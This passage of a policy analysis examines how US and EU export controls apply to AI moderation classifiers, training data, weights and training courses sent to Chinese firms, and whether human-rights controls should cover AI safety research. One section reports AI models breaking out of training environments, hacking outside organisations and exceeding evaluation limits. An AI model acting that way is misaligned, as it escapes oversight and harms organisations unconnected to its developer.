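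EU law reaches the same result for a different reason. Posting code online can count as an export under *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), and Article 5 has no exemption for public information. But Article 5 does not cover the French laboratory's code, because its developers did not specially design it for covert surveillance.

The regulation does not make clear whether an open-source surveillance tool would be exempt from Article 5. The notes to Annex I exempt public information, but Article 5 concerns items outside that annex. The regulation's introduction calls for a common approach to these exemptions in academic work, which gives some support for applying them to unlisted items too.

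### A recipe and labelled data emailed to SenseTime

Suppose instead that the laboratory emails SenseTime an unpublished recipe for training the classifier, along with thousands of labelled examples, and has no plans to publish them. Neither exclusion applies. The recipe fits the definition of technology because it is information necessary to develop software.

The labelled data is a less certain case. The laboratory could argue that another set of examples would work as well, so this one is not "necessary". But BIS warns companies working with listed universities that the input data for a research project may be subject to the EAR, even if the results are not. Relying on the narrower reading of "necessary" would be risky.

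No entry on the Commerce Control List covers the recipe or the data, so both are probably EAR99. The laboratory could normally send them to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. However, the Xinjiang listing includes EAR99 items, so the laboratory would need a licence to send them to any of the listed organisations. BIS would probably refuse, because its more lenient policy for safety goods covers items like explosives detectors, not text classifiers.

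The requirement covers only items subject to the EAR. The laboratory could still tell SenseTime that classifiers usually improve with more varied examples, because such general knowledge is not "technology" under the EAR.

The result also depends on which SenseTime company receives the email, because the entry names only Beijing SenseTime. But BIS warns that a sister company acting as a front for the listed one is probably breaking the rules. It encourages exporters to check that the affiliate is legally separate and will not pass the items on. This may be difficult to check if the two companies share a research team. Giving the material to a Beijing SenseTime employee visiting California does not avoid the problem, because that may be a deemed export.

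The French laboratory would not need a licence under Article 5, because moderation data is not a cyber-surveillance item, regardless of the buyer's record. SenseTime's work for the police would be a warning sign if the laboratory were selling such an item.

### Trained weights supplied to a police contractor

A Chinese company that builds software for the police is not on any restricted-party list. It wants the trained weights of a moderation classifier so it can run the classifier on its own servers.

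Weights that the laboratory keeps private are subject to the EAR. The control list no longer has an entry for model weights, and the repealed entry would probably not have covered a classifier. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It excluded open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Most moderation classifiers are trained with far less computation, so the weights are probably EAR99.

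The rules on recipients do not restrict this transfer. The recipient is not on the Entity List. BIS's separate rule on military end users counts national police as military, but for China it covers only items with particular control numbers, not EAR99 items. Even the 2024 proposal on foreign security services would generally have exempted EAR99 items.

BIS also requires a licence when a listed organisation is the end user. Weights that the contractor bought for the Urumqi police, a listed bureau, would therefore need one even if only the contractor's name was on the order.

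It is less clear whether BIS could stop the sale with an "is informed" letter. Just Security describes this power as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department read its powers more broadly in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which cited military intelligence and emerging technology. Neither reading obviously covers ordinary policing.

### Whether a visible filter is covert surveillance

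The French laboratory must decide whether the weights are a cyber-surveillance item. It has only a weak argument that they are not dual-use. The regulation requires both civil and military uses, but armed forces also need to sort large amounts of text. The classifier also analyses data from an information system, and the Council of the European Union says that one such capability is enough. The laboratory must then decide whether it specially designed the classifier for covert surveillance.

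Under the guidelines, surveillance is covert when people cannot objectively expect it. When a chatbot refuses a request or a platform tells a user that it has blocked a post, the user can tell that a system has examined the text, so this filtering would generally not be covert. The listed control on internet surveillance systems also does not apply to social networks or commercial search engines, which process data that users give them. This exclusion supports the same conclusion, but only by analogy, because moderation classifiers are not on the control list.

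The contractor might use a filter that shows users a refusal but secretly reports their names to the police. Under the guidelines, this undisclosed use could make the surveillance covert, but the developer must also have designed the product for that purpose. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether the rules cover such a filter. SIPRI has the same doubt about facial recognition with visible cameras.

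A platform could also hide posts without telling their authors. This is covert, but if the filter doesn't record who wrote what, it may be censorship without surveillance. Article 5 covers only surveillance technology, so it may not apply to such a filter even if the buyer's purpose is repression.

The laboratory's weights fall outside the controls because they were designed mainly for moderation, not covert surveillance. That could change if the laboratory retrained them, at the contractor's request, to find dissidents in private messages. If the laboratory then knew that the police intended to use the system for repression, it would have to notify the French authority.

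### Hands-on training for university researchers

An engineer from the laboratory spends two weeks teaching researchers at a Chinese university to train and test classifiers. If she uses only published material, she releases nothing subject to the EAR. If she explains the unpublished recipe, she releases EAR99 technology, but she normally needs no licence because the university is not on the Entity List. The same is true if the researchers come to California. The restrictions on support by US persons do not apply either, because they do not cover repression.

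She does need to know who is in the room. BIS applies a listed organisation's licence requirements to its employees, so she could need a licence if a Beijing SenseTime engineer is there. BIS does not extend a listed university's requirements to its students, though their enrolment is a red flag. Berkeley Lab tells its staff to check Chinese universities against the China Defence Universities Tracker, a database funded by the US State Department. This check is an extra precaution and does not create a licence requirement.

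The separate US arms export rules are much stricter. They treat training a foreign person to design or develop a defence article as an export, even if the training is entirely oral. The EAR have no equivalent rule for teaching people to build a classifier.

In the EU, the article on technical assistance does not cover use for repression, so a French engineer could teach the same course without a licence. Emailing her unpublished notes to the university would be an export, but Article 5 would apply only if the notes were themselves a cyber-surveillance item.

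| Transfer | US rules, including the Entity List | Wassenaar entries | EU Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Published paper with open code | Escapes at the first step: not subject to the EAR | Escapes at classification | Escapes: not specially designed for covert surveillance |
| (b) Unpublished recipe and labelled data emailed to SenseTime | Caught at the recipient check if sent to Beijing SenseTime, though the status of the data is less certain | Escapes at classification | Escapes: not specially designed for covert surveillance |
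| (c) Classifier weights supplied to an unlisted police contractor | Escapes at the recipient check, unless a listed police bureau is the end user | Escapes at classification | Escapes on design purpose, unless the laboratory adapts the weights for covert surveillance |
| (d) Training at an unlisted university | Escapes at the first step if the material is published, otherwise at the recipient check | Escapes at classification | Escapes: teaching in person is technical assistance, which has its own article |

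### What the encryption cases decided

BIS could try to control published work by narrowing the exclusion, but it would have to contend with the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Bratus and colleagues compare the 2013 intrusion-software controls to these rules. They recall that the FBI investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the widely used encryption program PGP, from 1993 to 1996 for exporting munitions without a licence.

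Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. The next year a federal district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking).

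At the end of 1996 the government moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department. Under the new rules, anyone could export source code printed in a book, but exporting the same code electronically generally required a licence. The district court rejected these rules too. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that decision two to one in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*.

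The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected that the rules applied before publication and gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The rules also set no firm deadline for a final decision and gave applicants no right to have a court review a refusal.

The panel did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open whether the Constitution protects object code. Its ruling has little force as precedent because the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules so that people could post encryption source code online if they notified officials. The case returned to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining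 rules in the way Bernstein feared.

Other courts differed on how much protection code should receive. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a district court in Washington upheld a licence requirement for a disk of encryption code, although the same code was available in a printed book. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should also consider what the code can do. The Second Circuit treated even object code as speech in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did.

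### How the cases apply to papers, code and weights

A paper about moderation has the strongest protection, and open source code has nearly as much. A rule requiring researchers to get a licence before publishing either one would resemble the rules challenged in *Bernstein*. It would probably share one of their faults, limited judicial review, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the main statute that lets courts review agency decisions.

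Lawyers can reasonably disagree about how the First Amendment applies to model weights. Researchers share weights so that others can check and study their results, and *Corley* suggests that speech need not be easy for people to read. But people usually value weights for what a computer can do with them. Under *Junger* and *Corley*, a court could uphold a restriction aimed at that function, especially if researchers remained free to describe their methods.

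Bernstein wanted to address the public, whereas a licence requirement for a private transfer, such as an email to SenseTime, would depend on the recipient and leave the laboratory free to publish. The government could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in how to resolve disputes peacefully. The laboratory could reply that the Court relied heavily on the dangers of terrorism, so the decision has little bearing on a course at a Chinese university.

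### What governments would have to change

To control the published paper, BIS would have to amend the exclusion, as it has for some encryption software and firearm files. A court could then strike down the amendment, and Congress could not remove that risk with an ordinary law.

The gap in the SenseTime example is easier to close. The Entity List committee could add the parent company and other subsidiaries by name. If it had specific facts about the police contractor's role in repression, it could also add the contractor under the power described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*. Either change would cover unpublished recipes, data and weights without anyone having to define a moderation technique.

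BIS could also adopt an end-use rule, which would require a licence for any item that the exporter knows someone will use for political censorship or repression. BIS can act quickly. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. An end-use rule would cover contractors that officials had not yet identified. But it would also cover ordinary office software if the exporter knew of such a use, and it would miss a classifier whose seller knew nothing about the buyer's plans.

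The university course would be harder to control. If BIS listed the university, the engineer would need a licence to share her unpublished recipe, but she could still teach from published papers. Controlling the teaching would require a rule on assistance, like the one for arms. Congress granted a power in December 2022 that concerns support for foreign security services, so it would probably not cover an ordinary university.

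EU governments could control the classifier weights without amending Article 5. Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state require licences for unlisted dual-use items on human rights grounds, even if the items are not for covert surveillance. Once the Commission has published a member state's list of these items, exporters elsewhere in the EU also need a licence if their own authority informs them of a human rights concern. SIPRI reports that Germany and Spain have put data-retention systems on their national lists. France could likewise list moderation classifiers, along with unpublished recipes and data.

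A national list could also cover open code unless France exempted published material. To control the course, the EU would need to add repression to the uses that its article on technical assistance covers.

### Separating a safety filter from a censorship filter

A new list entry would have to define which moderation techniques it controls. The simplest definition, software that detects and blocks specified content, would cover both the nerve-agent classifier and every spam filter. Bratus and colleagues criticised the 2013 definition of intrusion software for equating a technique with one of its uses, and the same criticism would apply to this definition.

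Their alternative definition depended on whether a user or administrator had given informed permission. This works for spyware, because the target has not agreed to it, but someone who asks a chatbot for a nerve-agent recipe has not agreed to the safety filter either. If the operator's permission were enough, the test would exempt the safety filter, but also a censorship filter that a state-owned internet provider installed on its own network.

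A definition based on labels would work better. An entry could cover classifiers and datasets specially designed to identify peaceful political or religious expression. It would include a classifier trained to find posts about the Tiananmen Square massacre but not one trained to find nerve-agent recipes. Officials could check what a classifier detects by examining its training labels or running it on test messages.

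The entry would still need exemptions. Researchers who measure censorship also use labelled political text, and a platform might classify political posts to check election claims. Some products would combine controlled and uncontrolled functions. For example, China's AI safety standard puts subversion and terrorism under the heading of socialist values, so a company might sell one classifier for the whole category. A licence could allow the terrorism part only if the developer could separate it from the rest.

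A definition based on the labels a classifier is trained to detect would not cover a training recipe or a course, because the same instructions work for detecting text about nerve agents or about Tiananmen. Even a classifier that the definition permits could help a censor who had new examples and enough skill to retrain it. Officials could control these transfers only by looking at the recipient and the intended use.

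In the United States, a more precise definition could also be harder to defend in court. An entry that singled out political and religious expression would depend on the content of the data and code, and courts usually apply their strictest test to content-based restrictions on speech. The government could reply that it was regulating what the classifier does, not any opinion its developers express. A definition based only on blocking would make that reply easier but restrict much more ordinary safety work.

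## Whether human-rights controls should extend to AI safety research

Governments could require licenses for many private transfers of moderation techniques, often just by adding names to existing lists, but few people have publicly debated whether they should. No published work appears to advocate human-rights-based export controls on AI safety research, so a supporter would have to build the case from arguments about related subjects. Opponents can draw on more published work, though most of it concerns controls on AI models and chips.

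Two works come close to the idea of extending human-rights controls to AI safety research. One is *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), which describes a "bad principal problem". It defines alignment as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended, so better alignment helps a developer who wants to misuse the system. The paper's remedies, however, concern access to powerful AI. It recommends that governments keep malicious actors away from large computing clusters, limit the open release of the most powerful models and punish misuse. It also suggests sharing some findings only with groups working to reduce AI risks, but the reason it gives is that such findings could speed up AI progress in general. The paper describes alignment work as extremely valuable and recommends that public institutions support it.

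*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does propose restricting research by subject. It cites the deemed-export rule and the old US controls on cryptography as precedents, and suggests that governments could start by restricting the publication and funding of research. But the ban would cover research that makes AI more capable, including the design of more efficient AI chips. Neither work proposes licensing safety methods to keep governments from using them for repression.

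### Avoiding complicity

Under the complicity argument, an engineer who helps a police contractor tune a classifier to find posts about the Tiananmen Square massacre shares responsibility for the resulting censorship, even if the contractor could have hired someone else. The argument applies whether or not a control would reduce censorship, so supporters of the Xinjiang listing can use it as part of their defense.

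*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, supports the technical premise of the argument. It says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training, can teach a model Chinese Communist Party ideology just as well as freedom and equality. RAND's main concern is that China would gain technology it could use against the United States and its allies, and the paper makes no argument about complicity.

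The natural reply is that responsibility depends on what a person knows and how directly they help. The engineer knows the client and the purpose, while a researcher who publishes a general training method has thousands of readers and can't refuse any of them. A supporter of controls could answer that researchers can no longer claim not to know, since Ryan and colleagues have documented how Chinese developers use preference training for political control. But Chinese censors also rely on ordinary advances in language models, so this standard would make most AI researchers complicit.

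Refusing to help can also make someone partly responsible for harm. If a laboratory withholds a classifier that detects requests for nerve-agent recipes, and a Chinese chatbot then gives an attacker a recipe, the victims could reasonably ask why the laboratory didn't share the classifier. Avoiding complicity is therefore a strong reason to prohibit knowingly providing help tailored to repression, but a weak reason to restrict safety research in general.

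### Consistency with other controls

The United States already requires export licences for fingerprint analysers and water cannon on human rights grounds. A supporter of extending these controls to AI safety research could ask why an American company needs a licence to send a fingerprint analyser to many foreign police forces, but not to send a classifier built to find dissidents to an unlisted police contractor. The difference is hard to justify on principle. Freedom House and other groups have made a similar case for controlling more kinds of surveillance technology, but not for controlling safety techniques.

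However, the Xinjiang listing is more lenient towards safety goods such as explosives detectors. A consistent policy would treat the nerve-agent classifier somewhat like a detector, and the classifier built to find dissidents like the fingerprint analyser. The comparison is imperfect because the owner of the nerve-agent classifier could retrain it to find dissidents.

In *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist, favours dividing AI tools in a similar way. He would allow strict limits on the most advanced models built for military or surveillance use, while letting beneficial tools move more freely. He also wants clear exemptions for academic projects, non-commercial research and open-source development, subject to safeguards. He does not discuss moderation techniques, which could fall into either category.

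### Leverage and a public norm

A licence requirement could give a government bargaining power. RAND judged in January 2025 that the United States clearly led China in technical safety work, so American laboratories may have had methods that Chinese developers wanted. Officials could approve transfers to companies that accepted conditions, such as letting outsiders test their models for political censorship. Even if officials approved every application, they would learn which companies were seeking help and for what.

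A government's threat to withhold safety methods is credible only if withholding them would hurt the other side more than itself. If a method prevents accidents or terrorism, withholding it may also harm the government that made the threat. Bargaining can also weaken a human rights measure, as the US suspension of the Affiliates Rule during the trade truce suggests.

A control could also have value as a public norm. Companies would know what kind of work their government considers unacceptable, and an engineer would have a reason to refuse a client. Other countries could adopt the same rule, much as more than twenty endorsed the 2023 code of conduct on dual-use exports and human rights.

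People may apply an unclear norm more broadly than the government intended. Hoefer warned in April 2025 that adding many AI companies to the Entity List, especially for vague reasons, could chill research and academic partnerships. NeurIPS's short-lived policy of March 2026 showed how easily this can happen. A government could reduce the risk by condemning specific conduct, such as adapting a system to find peaceful dissidents, and stating that ordinary safety research remains welcome.

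### Whether withholding would change much

Preference training, data filtering and content classifiers are published methods, and Chinese laboratories develop new versions themselves. A licence requirement cannot make these methods secret again. A control introduced now could affect only what is still private, such as unpublished refinements, labelled data, trained weights and practical help.

A supporter of controls can reply that unpublished details and help from experienced engineers are valuable. Papers often leave out the failed attempts and small adjustments that make a method work reliably, and an experienced engineer can save a developer months. RAND accepts that there is some truth in the objection that China's researchers would eventually discover most of the same technical secrets, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress becomes much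 faster.

RAND's reply is more persuasive for military competition, where being first may decide the outcome, than for censorship. A censor who gets a better filter six months late can still use it for years. The delay would help some people, but probably not enough to justify restricting a whole field of research.

Experience with US chip controls gives another reason for doubt. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites work arguing that the controls led Chinese companies to design products without American parts. It also cites a Brookings argument that they may have accelerated Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. This evidence is disputed and does not concern safety techniques. But a method should be easier to replace than an advanced chip, because a developer can copy it from a paper without building a factory.

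### Safety failures that cross borders

A government that withholds safety methods from a rival may make its own citizens less safe. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes incidents from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the intended limits of safety evaluations. These incidents show that Chinese and American developers face some of the same problems, and that a laboratory's mistake can harm organisations unconnected to it.

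The United States has helped a rival with safety before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says this was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

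According to RAND, the United States did not share the devices with China or Pakistan, although circumstances tended to favour sharing them. One obstacle was the lack of earlier contact between experts. RAND concludes that some engagement with Chinese AI experts now could make cooperation possible later. A broad control on safety research could prevent that contact, even if officials were willing to approve a particular transfer in an emergency.

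American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over their launch. RAND sees a similar danger in AI, where sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations drive faster. The Chinese military might start using a system that had become more controllable but was still unreliable, and cause a crisis. This is a serious objection to the claim that safety work always benefits everyone, but it applies less to some techniques, such as filters that block nerve-agent recipes, which are unlikely to make military commanders trust an autonomous weapon.

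The nuclear precedent has only limited relevance to repression. The Soviet government persecuted its critics, but locks on warheads did not help it do so. The precedent supports sharing a safety method with a repressive state when the method has no repressive use, but it offers no guidance on a classifier that can be used for both safety and repression.

The US and China have since made limited progress on AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S.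 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Such talks can also serve American interests more directly. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Human rights controls need not interfere with any of this, because incident reports are usually useless to censors and a government could explicitly exempt them.

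### Which areas rivals could cooperate in

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most detailed guide to separating safer cooperation from riskier cooperation. They consider four risks:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide.
- It could help a rival's capabilities more than one's own.
- It could reveal sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
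- It could give a partner an opportunity to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then examine four areas of research and judge verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not advise against cooperation in the latter two.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Partners can often limit the check to facts they have agreed to share, as the Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of cameras on observation flights. There is still some risk that an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security systems. Bucknall and colleagues suggest making hidden backdoors in verification tools easier to find by developing the tools openly and paying people to look for flaws.

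Protocols include safety frameworks and shared definitions of an AI incident. They mostly record what the partners already know, so they are unlikely to advance capabilities or expose secrets. However, governments and companies can use international standards to promote their own interests.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because a partner could use the same computers or software to build more powerful models. Evaluations can also reveal how to get the best performance from a model on a dangerous task. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could avoid some of this risk by evaluating less sensitive behaviour, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content.

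Repression is not among the four risks, and Bucknall and colleagues do not discuss censorship. They say that their list is not comprehensive, so this is a gap and not a finding that the risk is small. Adding repression could change the ranking of particular projects:

| Area | Assessment by Bucknall and colleagues | Possible repressive use, which they do not consider |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Less challenging | Methods for tracing the origin of AI-generated media might help police identify the person who made it |
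| Protocols | Less challenging | A shared standard on "harmful content" could lend international approval to political blocking |
| Infrastructure | More challenging | Tools that monitor AI systems could also screen users' messages for political content |
| Evaluations | More challenging | Tests for false content could measure how well a model follows an official account of history |

The last example is the most troubling, because Bucknall and colleagues choose it as a topic that rivals could discuss safely. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) raises a similar difficulty by recommending that official talks avoid national security and concentrate on the safety of commercial products. China's national standard for generative AI includes political content among the risks that developers must control, so talks about product safety could easily turn to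 censorship.

RAND prefers non-technical topics, such as risk management and incident reporting. Discussing these avoids most of the technical transfer that could help a censor, and the United States could learn from the discussions too. China's three existing AI regulations all require some form of incident reporting, so its officials have practical experience with it.

### Export rules that already hinder safety testing

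Opponents of extending the controls can also cite Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), who argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules against spreading weapons technology are making it harder to test whether AI models could help someone build a biological weapon.

To test a model, experts might ask it to design a pathogen, write a laboratory protocol or explain how to produce a toxin. They record its answers and how easily they can bypass its safeguards. Some of this material may be controlled technology, such as unpublished information on producing ricin or the 1918 influenza virus. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and an American tester who shares the results with a British colleague in California may be making a deemed export.

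A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their evaluations within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a company may have to delay its model, exclude foreign experts or risk breaking the law. The Commerce Department's rules let exporters send some biological technology without a licence to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's arms rules are stricter, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents.

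OpenAI raised the same problem with the White House in October 2025. It listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation for tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The legal obstacle is well established, but its practical effect is less certain, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions and Bloomfield and colleagues do not identify any evaluation that a company cancelled because of the rules.

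Export controls may also encourage testing. A developer might be responsible for a deemed export if its public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, so it has a reason to check for such answers before release. Bloomfield and colleagues want to preserve this incentive while making the tests easier to conduct.

A human rights control on moderation techniques could create the same problem for more people. If BIS put unpublished classifiers on a control list and required a licence to export them to China, a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory might need a licence to receive the source code and training methods for a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons. The June order on Anthropic's models had a similar effect, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

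Supporters of controls can reply that good drafting would prevent this, and the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions show that governments can write rules that protect defensive work. But those exemptions took four years to negotiate, and AI developers may replace their models several times in that period. A government would therefore need to protect safety work from the beginning.

### The risk of retaliation

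China could respond to controls on safety research by restricting its own researchers or technology. Under its draft catalogue of October 2026, for example, officials could stop issuing automatic licences for joint research. China's national science association had already stopped funding attendance at NeurIPS in response to perceived discrimination.

Nobody appears to have published this objection about safety research specifically. Hoefer argues more broadly that even allies and neutral countries may build AI systems outside American influence if they find US controls unpredictable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to AI models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect, though that argument concerns models more than the research behind their safeguards.

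A defender of human-rights controls can reply that a government that always gave in to threats of retaliation could never restrict exports to a powerful repressive state. This is a good reason not to treat retaliation as decisive. But the United States would lose more if China retaliated against safety work than if it banned some ordinary products, because the United States needs information about dangerous failures in Chinese models. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reported that hopes for a global approach to AI safety rest on cooperation between the two countries. A control limited to help for the police would give China less reason to end that cooperation than a rule covering safety research in general.

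### Comparing possible designs

Governments could respond in at least five ways, and could combine several of them:

| Design | What it would stop | What it might deter by accident | How well officials could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of controlled techniques | Private transfers of tools and data made for political censorship | Research on censorship, and safety work with foreign colleagues | Poorly for methods, better for finished products |
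| End-user controls only | Unpublished help to named organisations | Lawful contact with those organisations | Fairly well, except for affiliates and intermediaries |
| Control of hands-on assistance | Training and engineering work for repressive users | Teaching and informal advice, if the rule is vague | Fairly well for paid projects, poorly for conversations |
| A licence exception for safety work | Nothing by itself | Little, since its purpose is to reduce such effects | Depends on records and audits |
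| Voluntary due diligence | Projects that institutions choose to refuse | Some lawful work at cautious institutions | No legal enforcement, though funders could require it |

A list of techniques would be the most direct approach, but it would work poorly for general methods. The draft agreement on superintelligence could at least identify research that makes AI more capable, because its drafters consider capability itself dangerous. Whether preference training is repressive, by contrast, depends on which answers the developer rewards. The draft agreement also cites cryptography controls as a precedent, which should worry its supporters because the US government relaxed those controls after losing in court.

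End-user controls don't require regulators to define a repressive technique, but Hoefer considers the Entity List too blunt for AI because it often fails to separate dangerous organisations from legitimate ones. Universities' response to the Xinjiang listing partly supports him, because they sometimes went well beyond its requirements. BIS could reduce this problem by publishing more of its evidence and explaining which kinds of research remain lawful. It would still have to keep finding new subsidiaries and suppliers.

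Controlling hands-on assistance fits the complicity argument best. US rules already restrict such help, including any service that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even this restriction could worry someone testing a model's biological knowledge, although they believe such testing should be legal.

Similar wording would be much too broad if applied to repression, because almost any improvement to a Chinese chatbot might benefit a government that censors it. A better rule would cover people who knowingly adapt a system to identify or suppress peaceful expression for a government or its contractor. It would apply to an engineer who tunes a classifier to find posts about Tiananmen, but not to someone who gives a public lecture on classifiers. Investigators could look for contracts, payments and messages about the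 purpose of the work. They would probably miss much of the informal help, and a court might object if the rule covered teaching from published papers.

A licence exception would protect safety work from one of the other controls. Bloomfield and colleagues propose such an exception for biosecurity evaluations, with conditions such as screening staff, keeping records for the government and undergoing periodic audits. They also suggest limiting it to foreign nationals from low-risk countries. That limit makes sense for weapons information, but it would exclude many of the Chinese researchers and developers whose safety work could prevent accidents.

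An exception for moderation techniques would need a different limit, based on the safeguard's purpose. It could cover work to block weapons recipes or stop an AI agent from attacking other computers, but not work to block political opposition. A general exception for "AI safety" could also cover the restrictions on political content in China's standards. The laboratory could keep the labels and test questions so that officials could check what it had helped to build, though the recipient could still retrain the filter later.

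Voluntary due diligence would cost less and could begin immediately. Many governments already advise academics to consider whether someone could misuse their research, check partners against sanctions lists and look for military links. Bucknall and colleagues note that few such procedures deal with the details of a particular technology. Guest and colleagues recommend that public institutions ask how a proposed alignment project might reduce or increase risk, and consult outside experts. Ball and Hackemann's proposals for greater openness would fit this approach.

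Before a joint project begins, funders could require researchers to state what content the partner wants to detect, who will choose the labels and whether the system will report users to the authorities. The requirement would not stop a company determined to sell to the police, but it could help a university that would otherwise check only for military links and approve a civilian partner's project on political censorship.
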